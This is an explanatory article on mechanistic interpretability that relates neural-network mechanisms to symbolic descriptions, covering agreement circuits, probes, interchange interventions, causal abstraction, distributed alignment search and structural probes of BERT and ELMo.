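# Relating mechanistic algorithms in neural networks to symbolic descriptions of their behaviour

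## What are the two levels, and why is relating them hard?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they have no labels. People nevertheless explain what a trained network does in discrete terms, saying for example that it follows a rule, parses a sentence or carries the one when adding. Such an explanation is a symbolic description: a rule, grammar, program or diagram of named variables that a person can read. The network's mechanism is the set of parts, and the causal relations between them, that produce the behaviour.

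How symbolic descriptions relate to mechanisms is an old question in linguistics and cognitive science, and since about 2020 it has also occupied the field of mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the field's first explicit definition came from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compared the work to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is helpful but slightly too optimistic. Unlike most compiled programs, a trained network never had source code, so there may be no single text to recover.

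### How a transformer produces a word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model writes an answer by repeatedly appending one token and running again.

The first step turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia-1b, a small, openly released model). From there on, every position in the text has its own running vector, and the layers of the network modify it. The values inside the network during a run are its activations. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

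h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus all the outputs added so far. Researchers can therefore examine what one component contributed, and remove or replace that contribution alone.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several parallel heads; Pythia-1b has eight in each of its 16 layers. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to mix the values and adds the result to the current position's vector. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head whose query at "cabinet"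 matches the key at "keys" can add information about "keys" to the vector at "cabinet".

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons, 8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

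No part of this arithmetic is labelled as a noun or a plural. Nor does each neuron necessarily stand for one concept, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Barez and colleagues add that models sometimes encode a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many numbers. Anyone trying to find where a network stores whether the subject is singular or plural therefore has to decide what to look for, such as a single neuron or a direction.

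### Rules, programs and grammars

For example, the rule "a present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject" specifies which outputs are correct but gives no procedure for producing them.

A program specifies a procedure. For example, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives a short program for completing "The capital of France is". The program raises the scores of words associated with France, words associated with capitals, and words associated with the two together. It then combines the scores and returns the word with the highest total.

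A grammar describes how expressions fit together. Take these three lines, in which the vertical bar means "or":

Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase

NounPhrase → the Noun | the Noun PrepPhrase

PrepPhrase → Preposition NounPhrase

They generate "the keys" and "the keys to the cabinet" as noun phrases. They also generate "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", because the second and third lines can each expand the other's output. The grammar assigns structure as well as word order. In all three phrases, "keys" is the head, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. In the two longer ones, "cabinet" is inside a smaller phrase.

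### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to do so, and the implementation level concerns the physical or other parts that carry out those steps. In an example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a cash register performs addition. It may do so in decimal notation, starting with the least significant digits and carrying, or in binary. Either procedure can run on mechanical wheels or on silicon.

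He and colleagues sort claims about language models in the same way. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level. "It first locates the subject, then identifies its number, then the number of the verb" describes an algorithm, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" describes the implementation. For a neural network, the implementation usually means weights, heads and activations rather than the chips underneath, though this choice is partly for convenience. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, point out that the levels can be applied to a whole system or to one of its components, and that symbolic and neural descriptions can both be true of a single system. For example, a route-planning program may follow a symbolic search procedure while using a neural network to estimate where to search next.

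Symbolic descriptions mostly belong to Marr's upper two levels, and mechanisms to the lowest. Relating them is hard because a fact at one level determines little about the next. You can know that a cash register adds without knowing whether it works in decimal. Vilas and colleagues make the general point that different algorithms can realise the same capacity, so studying the capacity alone cannot identify the algorithm.

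Even the top-level description, such as "it counts", may hold only roughly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because 30 appears more often in text.

### Which noun does the verb agree with?

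Subject-verb agreement is a simple example of the problem. Suppose a network reads "the keys" and predicts "are". It may be following the subject rule (the verb agrees with the head of the subject) or the nearest-noun rule (the verb agrees with the most recent noun). Both rules predict "are", so more examples like this one can't show which rule the network is following. The rules make different predictions after "the keys to the cabinet", where the subject rule still predicts "are" but the nearest-noun rule predicts "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor.

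McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested how networks resolve this ambiguity. They trained networks to put past-tense sentences into the present, such as "my yak swam" into "my yak swims". The past tense does not show number, so the network has to work out the verb form from the nouns. Every training sentence fitted both rules. One network was an LSTM, which reads words one after another, and another had a tree-shaped design and received the correct parse of each sentence. On new sentences like those in training, both got the whole sentence right 96% of the time (the median over 100 training runs). On sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam", where the rules disagree, the LSTM got the main verb right 4% of the time and the tree network 94%. The two networks therefore behaved according to different rules, despite having the same training data and the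 same score on the ordinary test.

A better test exposes the difference, but it may leave a further one hidden. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) observes that in these materials the first noun is always the subject of the main verb. A network that simply agrees with the first noun would therefore pass the test as well. It takes another kind of sentence to catch it:

| Beginning of sentence | Nearest noun | First noun | Head of subject |
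|---|---|---|---|
| the keys … | are | are | are |
| the keys to the cabinet … | is | are | are |
| near the windows the key to the cabinets … | are | are | is |

Behavioural research continues in this way, but even if a network gave the subject rule's answer on every sentence anyone tried, we still wouldn't know what procedure it used. One such network might search back from the verb for a noun that no preposition introduces. Another might store a single value, "singular" or "plural", and update it at each noun unless a preposition has just occurred. Both would answer "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", and their different algorithms implement the same rule, at least on simple sentences.

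Networks that may well share an algorithm can also differ one level further down. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b. They used pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. The model scored 99.0% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, but the parts responsible changed over that period. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the information about the subject's number to the position before the verb. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so. This shift happened during ordinary training on text, without the researchers training a new rule into the model.

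Separate training runs can also produce different mechanisms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a pilot with very small transformers that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the upper layer cut accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth, part of the information went through the lower layer, and accuracy fell that far only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

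A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour on some task. Yao and colleagues assembled one for the fully trained Pythia-1b from 18 neurons and the single head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The other eight act just before the verb, where they promote or suppress the matching verb form. The circuit accounts for most of the effect, but one of the old heads in layer 15 still carries some of the signal. A circuit is thus usually smaller than the full mechanism, and listing its parts does not identify the algorithm they carry out.

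### Probes and interchange interventions

Researchers often start looking inside a network with a probe, a small model that they train to read a property from the activations. For agreement, they would record the vector at "cabinet" for many sentences, label each vector by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the vector by learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not use it, because later layers may ignore it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that probes could read variables describing the hierarchical structure from the small agreement networks, yet the networks did not need those variables to choose the verb. A powerful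 probe may also learn the property by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses an internal value. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value with the one it takes on another input, runs the rest of the computation, and observes the output. Many papers call this activation patching, a name that also covers replacing the value with zero or an average. Yao and colleagues applied it to their sentence pairs. They measured the model's preference for the original sentence's verb as a difference of log probabilities, which averaged +3.48 before any change. Exchanging the singular sentence for the plural one, or the reverse, moved the average to −3.48. Exchanging only the output of the layer-13 head moved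 it to −1.25, so the model preferred the other verb. Exchanging the head's output therefore produced (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68%, of the effect of exchanging the whole sentence.

The same technique could distinguish the two imagined algorithms for the subject rule. Replacing the value a network holds at "to" should change the verb if the network carries the number forward word by word, but should have no effect if it looks back from the verb to the noun. Real networks may not match either algorithm exactly, and in Pythia-1b, neurons at the preposition do carry some of the agreement signal. Causal abstraction extends this reasoning from one value to a whole algorithm. It holds when interventions on a network and the matching interventions on a simpler model have matching effects, though more than one algorithm may meet this condition for the same network.

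### Top-down and bottom-up

Researchers differ over where to begin, and Vilas and colleagues call the two approaches top-down and bottom-up. Top-down work maps representations and operations that people have defined in advance onto components of the model. To study agreement, it would start from the subject rule, or from a program with a variable for the subject's number, and then search the activations for that variable. Bottom-up work aims to study the network without starting from a theory. It breaks the network into small elements, observes and perturbs them to learn what they do and how they interact, and builds more abstract descriptions from the results. A researcher working this way might first find that a certain head changes the verb, then discover that plural nouns activate the neurons feeding it, and only afterwards describe the whole as agreement with a subject.

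Both approaches study mechanisms, although many people use the word "mechanistic" only for bottom-up work. One project may use both. For example, Yao and colleagues first set out three things that any agreement circuit must do: store the number of the subject, transport it, and select the verb form. They then scored every MLP neuron at the subject for its influence on the verb, and looked at what activated the important ones to work out what they did.

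## When does a network count as implementing a symbolic algorithm?

A network can answer every test question correctly without following the procedure people expect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a clear example, using networks that take images of handwritten digits as input. The intended algorithm uses the shape of each digit, but some of the networks use the colour of the ink, which always indicates the right answer on ordinary images. These networks scored 100% on new ordinary images, but when the researchers overwrote up to two of their internal values, the intended algorithm predicted the networks' output incorrectly 52% of the time.

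Philosophers have asked what it takes for a brain or any other physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation and change in step with them. Critics replied that this condition is too easy to satisfy, and the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that the parts of the system must also stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make that idea precise. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models and ask whether the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network.

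### Running and translating

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Take a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations in children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. For AA and BB the answer is yes, because both pairs are equal. It is also yes for AB and CD, where both are unequal, but no for AB and CC. If the variables A1 to A4 stand for the four objects and take only the values 0 and 1, the obvious algorithm is this causal model:

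B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

An intervention overrides one of the functions. Setting B2 to 1, for example, replaces its function with the constant 1, so A3 and A4 no longer affect anything and C equals B1. A neural network is a causal model too, with a variable for every neuron, so a researcher can intervene on a neuron the same way as on B2.

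The alignment map connects the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no overlaps, and may leave some neurons out altogether. For each variable it also supplies a function from the values of those neurons to a value of the variable. Together these functions translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. This translation is usually written τ (tau). They also fix which intervention on the algorithm corresponds to a given intervention on the network, a second translation written ω (omega). The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

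τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) require that running the network under an intervention and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

A medical example shows how the condition can fail. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts that researchers once modelled total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease and found that raising it seemed both to increase and to decrease the risk. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising the total therefore corresponds to several interventions on the body with different results, and a model that includes only the total cannot predict them all.

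### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network that meets the condition for the equality task. It has thirteen neurons: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and one output. Each layer multiplies the row of values below it by a matrix of weights and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The weights are all 1, −1 or 0, except for the last two at the output, which are −0.99. Written out neuron by neuron, with h for the first hidden layer and g for the second, the network computes:

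h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

The network's answer is yes (C = 1) when y is 0 or less, and no (C = 0) when y is positive.

Readers checking this against the paper may find the last two weights given as +0.99, but they have to be negative, because with plus signs the network would answer no to two unequal pairs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, also subtract the corresponding terms in the formula for a larger hand-built network that does the same task. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work without these terms. They matter when objects can take other values, because two unequal pairs may then differ by unequal amounts, making g1 or g2 positive even though the answer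 should be yes.

The alignment map pairs each A with its input neuron and C with y. It assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 when the two are equal and 0 otherwise, and it does the same for B2 with h3 and h4. The four g neurons have no counterpart in the algorithm. The table shows two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention.

| Run | x1 to x4 | h1 to h4 | g1 to g4 | y | Network's answer | Algorithm (B1, B2, C) |
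|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |
| Source input | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| Base input, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |

In the base input both pairs are unequal. The weighted sum at the output is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is yes. In the source input both pairs are equal, every hidden neuron is 0, and the answer is also yes. For the interchange intervention, we rerun the base input but replace h1 and h2 with their values from the source, changing (1, 0) to (0, 0). The sum at the output becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer changes to no. The corresponding step in the algorithm sets B1 to its source value, 1, and leaves B2 at 0, so C becomes 0, which agrees with the network's answer. Since both inputs get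 a yes on their own, the intervention cannot have produced this result merely by carrying over the source's answer.

A single swap is weak evidence, but this network is small enough for a computer to test every swap. For their larger version, with three possible shapes as objects, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked all 81 inputs, every swap between two of them, and every swap that takes B1 from one source and B2 from another. The results matched the algorithm in every case. They also show that three operations are always enough to turn a network into an abstraction of this kind: drop the neurons that have no counterpart, merge the rest into groups, and merge the values of each group. Here, the last step merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "unequal".

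The match holds only for values that the network reaches on some input. If we set h1 and h2 both to 1, the rule for B1 would count them as equal, but the rest of the network would treat the first pair as unequal. No input produces that combination, and neither does an interchange intervention, because it copies its values from a run on an actual input.

### Scoring the match

For a trained network the agreement is seldom perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Write N(b, s) for the network's output on base input b after taking the aligned neurons from source input s, and A(b, s) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Over a set D of input pairs,

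IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) in D for which N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / (number of pairs in D)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A behavioural test is therefore a special case of IIA with no informative swaps.

In the hand-built network, swapping h1 and h2 together gives the algorithm's answer for all 256 pairs of inputs, an IIA of 100%. If a researcher had aligned B1 with h1 alone, swapping h1 would give the algorithm's answer for 176 of the 256 pairs, or 69%, and guessing would already score about 50% on a yes-or-no task. The neuron h1 is positive only when x1 is larger than x2, so it has the same value for the unequal pair (0, 1) as for an equal pair. The algorithm is exactly right for this network, and the score is low only because the alignment is wrong.

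### When no neuron matches

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 and 1:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, which counts as true if it is positive

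The network is right on all four inputs. The natural algorithm has one variable for p and another for q, which we align with h1 and h2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for p makes the algorithm compute "1 and 1", which is true. The same swap in the network changes h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which is false. The results differ because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q, so swapping one neuron brings over part of both.

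The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives two new coordinates:

u1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = p

u2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = q

Swapping u1 instead of h1 changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, and the answer is true, as the algorithm predicts. The network represents p and q separately and linearly, but along axes tilted relative to those of the neurons. The test on single neurons failed because it used the neurons' axes.

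Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation using translations, which are reversible recodings of a model's variables, such as rotations. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation, and it is always relative to a class of permitted translations.

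Another of their examples shows how much the answer depends on that class. It changes the equality algorithm so that D1 records whether the first pair is equal, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. Nothing uses D1, and no variable records whether the second pair is equal. But D1 and D2 agree exactly when the second pair is equal, so a reversible recoding turns this model into the original algorithm. The recoding turns simple interventions into odd ones. For example, setting B1 to 0 means setting D1 to 0 and also giving D2 a new function that depends only on the second pair. Many people would say the altered model does not really use the original algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that it does, but they add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. With no limit on the translations, almost any network would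 implement almost any algorithm, so in practice researchers mostly allow only rotations and other linear maps.

### Learning the rotation

In the small example we could read the angle off the weights. For a real network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm will get.
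2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R, which starts out arbitrary.
3. Replace the base's values in the chosen dimensions with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and work out its output.
5. Measure how far the network's output probabilities are from that output, and adjust R slightly to reduce the difference.

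Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only R changes. If P is the projection onto the chosen dimensions, the swap in step 3 amounts to

new h = h(base) + P(h(source) − h(base))

Everything outside the chosen subspace keeps its base value. Like a probe, R is trained on labelled examples, but the labels are the outputs that the algorithm predicts after an intervention. A direction that merely correlates with the variable is not enough, because changing the value along it must change the network's answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that researchers then treat a low-error map as sufficient evidence that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The strength of that evidence depends on how flexible the map was.

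### The equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on the equality task. They represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples. The network got all the training examples right, and all the test examples, whose vectors it had never seen. The team then compared three algorithms. The first computes both equalities and compares them. The second computes only the first pair's equality as a separate step and does everything else at the end. The third stores only the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not distinguish them. The table gives the best IIA at the first hidden layer.

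| Method of alignment | Both equalities | First equality only | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation (DAS) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Nearest alignment with whole neurons | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons, with eight of the rotated dimensions assigned to each equality. Even with one dimension per equality, the score was 0.88. The same algorithm scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and near chance in the third, probably because the network had by then combined the two equalities. The second algorithm's high score is not evidence against the first, since it is the same algorithm with one of its steps hidden. The third algorithm, which is a real alternative to the first, failed.

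As in the "p and q" network, neurons did not match the variables because training rewards correct outputs whether or not each variable has its own neuron. The equalities ended up spread over overlapping sets of neurons. However, the search over groups of neurons tried only runs of adjacent neurons, and for the first algorithm it did worse than the nearest whole-neuron alignment, so better groups existed than the ones it found. The experiment therefore shows that rotation finds a match where the practical alternatives do not, but it does not rule out every possible grouping. The scores are also the best of three attempts and come from the examples used to fit the rotation. I don't think memorisation explains the result, however, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free angles and the researchers fitted it to 640,000 examples.

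The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the task was 50%. The search could not raise IIA at all in small networks. It did raise IIA in networks with hidden layers far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random network contains many directions and some of them happen to change the output in the right way. The researchers found these results reassuring, which is justified for small networks, but the results also show that a score needs to be compared with that of a random network of the same size.

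A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a subspace stores the variable matched to it. After finding the subspace for "the first pair is equal", Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a second rotation to search inside it for the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.50, so the network seems to store the relation itself and not the two objects. They also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". The algorithm first records whether the one word entails the other and whether the sentences contain a negation, and then reverses the relation if they do. At layer 9 the two variables together reached an IIA of 1.00. But the identities of the words could be recovered from inside the subspace for word entailment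 with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace largely stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The algorithm therefore predicted every output correctly but was wrong about where the network computes entailment.

Searching is harder in large models, partly because someone has to choose the size of the subspace. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns the size. Zhang reports that its developers used it on Alpaca, a language model with billions of weights, and found variables of a simple algorithm for a numerical reasoning task. Asiaee (2026) writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that this made interchange interventions practical beyond small controlled settings.

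### What a score below 100% leaves undecided

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow for imperfect matches by defining approximate abstraction with three ingredients: a measure of how similar two states of the algorithm are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results. IIA is the case where similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the summary is the average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the largest error instead of the average, so an algorithm that is right on 99% of swaps could still do very badly. The distribution matters as much, because almost any algorithm will score well on a dataset full of swaps that should change nothing.

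A score of 0.78 could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong on every input, or exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest. It could also mean that the algorithm is right but the search failed to find a good alignment, as happened with the hand-built network that scored 69%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) addressed part of this problem by looking for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds exactly. The researchers built a graph of 1,000 inputs, joined two inputs whenever swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every input was joined to every other.

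Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use such graphs to diagnose middling scores. In one test they trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to work out the truth value of "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each of the three parts is true half the time. They hypothesised that a place in layer 7 held the final answer, and DAS gave an IIA of about 0.78. The graph then split the inputs into two groups, with high scores inside each group and low scores between them. "o1 and o2" was always false in one group, so the answer there was o3, and always true in the other. The place in layer 7 held o3, not the final answer. This roughly accounts for the IIA of 0.78, because if the three parts are independent, swapping o3 gives the output predicted for a swap of the whole answer 81% of the time.

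Li and colleagues recovered the whole algorithm by repeating the diagnosis on the missing part. They could also distinguish it from "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which has the same truth value on every input but different intermediate steps.

The same method showed which inputs fit a hypothesis about Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The model read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that it looks up the answer by the position of the statement. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the swap test in both directions. The hypothesis worked for questions about the first three statements and the last one, where IIA was 90%, but broke down for those in the middle.

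High scores within a group can be misleading, though. Li and colleagues looked in another model for a representation of the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so a representation can score highly within a group without encoding language in general.

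A high score also doesn't always favour the better explanation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested seven algorithms at each layer. The algorithm that computes the whole sum in a single step scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where nothing had yet been added. It predicts only that swapping enough of the activations will produce the source's answer, which is bound to be true. The more informative algorithms scored lower. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. After that, every algorithm with a partial sum was only partly accurate. The best fit was to add the first two numbers first, probably because attention in this model runs only backwards. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an algorithm with more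 structure has more chances to be wrong. They suggest using different algorithms for different inputs, and reporting how many inputs an explanation covers along with its IIA.

No score can also settle whether to treat a network's exceptions as part of its algorithm or as mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the equality algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and on a strict reading the network implements that algorithm. But the simpler algorithm may predict more about new inputs. It also lets us call the exception a mistake, which matters if we want to say that an internal state represents sameness and can do so incorrectly.

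## What do researchers find when they start from linguistic theory?

Linguists have worked out many of the distinctions that a grammar needs, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or which phrase a word belongs to. Researchers can look for these distinctions inside a language model. Early studies mainly used probes, while more recent ones intervene on the model to see whether a distinction affects its output.

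### Parse trees as distances

In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the chef has no food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear together in that order. A dependency tree shows this by linking each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "went" and "chef".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in the tree. A vector stores much besides grammar, so they looked for a matrix B that picks out the relevant part:

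|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of lines between word i and word j

They fitted a single B to a whole set of sentences with known trees. Squared distances suit trees well. If every line in the tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between "store" and "was", which are four lines apart, is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

To score the result, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each new sentence using the links with the smallest total distance, then counted how many of the true tree's links they had recovered. They tested BERT and ELMo, a 2018 model built from LSTMs.

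| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| The same kind of layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% |

The random layer has the same capacity as ELMo's trained layer, so the difference between 59.8% and 77.0% comes from what ELMo learned in training. The trees also fit in a small number of dimensions, since allowing B more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large, brought no further gain.

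A tree like this could explain subject-verb agreement, because the subject is one line away from the verb and any attractor is further away. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, shows sentences in which BERT's vectors for the subject and verb stay close as more plural nouns come between them. However, the verb was already in BERT's input in those sentences, and the recovered trees contained some odd mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. The experiment also did not test whether altering the distances would make BERT predict a different verb.

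### Does BERT work in stages?

Older language software often analysed text in a fixed order, labelling each word's part of speech, grouping words into phrases, linking words by dependencies, assigning semantic roles (who did what to whom), and then resolving coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for these five tasks and three others on the 24 layers of BERT-large. They measured which layers a probe relied on when it could combine all of them, and how much each additional layer improved its score. By both measures, the five tasks followed the traditional order from lower to higher layers.

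However, the two measures differed on which layers mattered most. For many tasks, the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes relied most on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can label correctly from shallow cues. The order also held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, and switched to a sports team only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

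Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this study and a similar one, accounting for each word's position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. They found no conclusive support for a neat separation by layer, but did find other, stronger regularities. The claim that BERT contains grammatical information has therefore held up better than the claim that it processes grammar in stages.

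### What a probe can learn by itself

Part of speech is often easy to guess from the word alone. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech labels were predicted correctly before BERT's first layer had processed the input. A probe could therefore score well by memorising a label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise. Their control task gives every word one of 45 labels at random, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

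| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless control task. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, a large MLP did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

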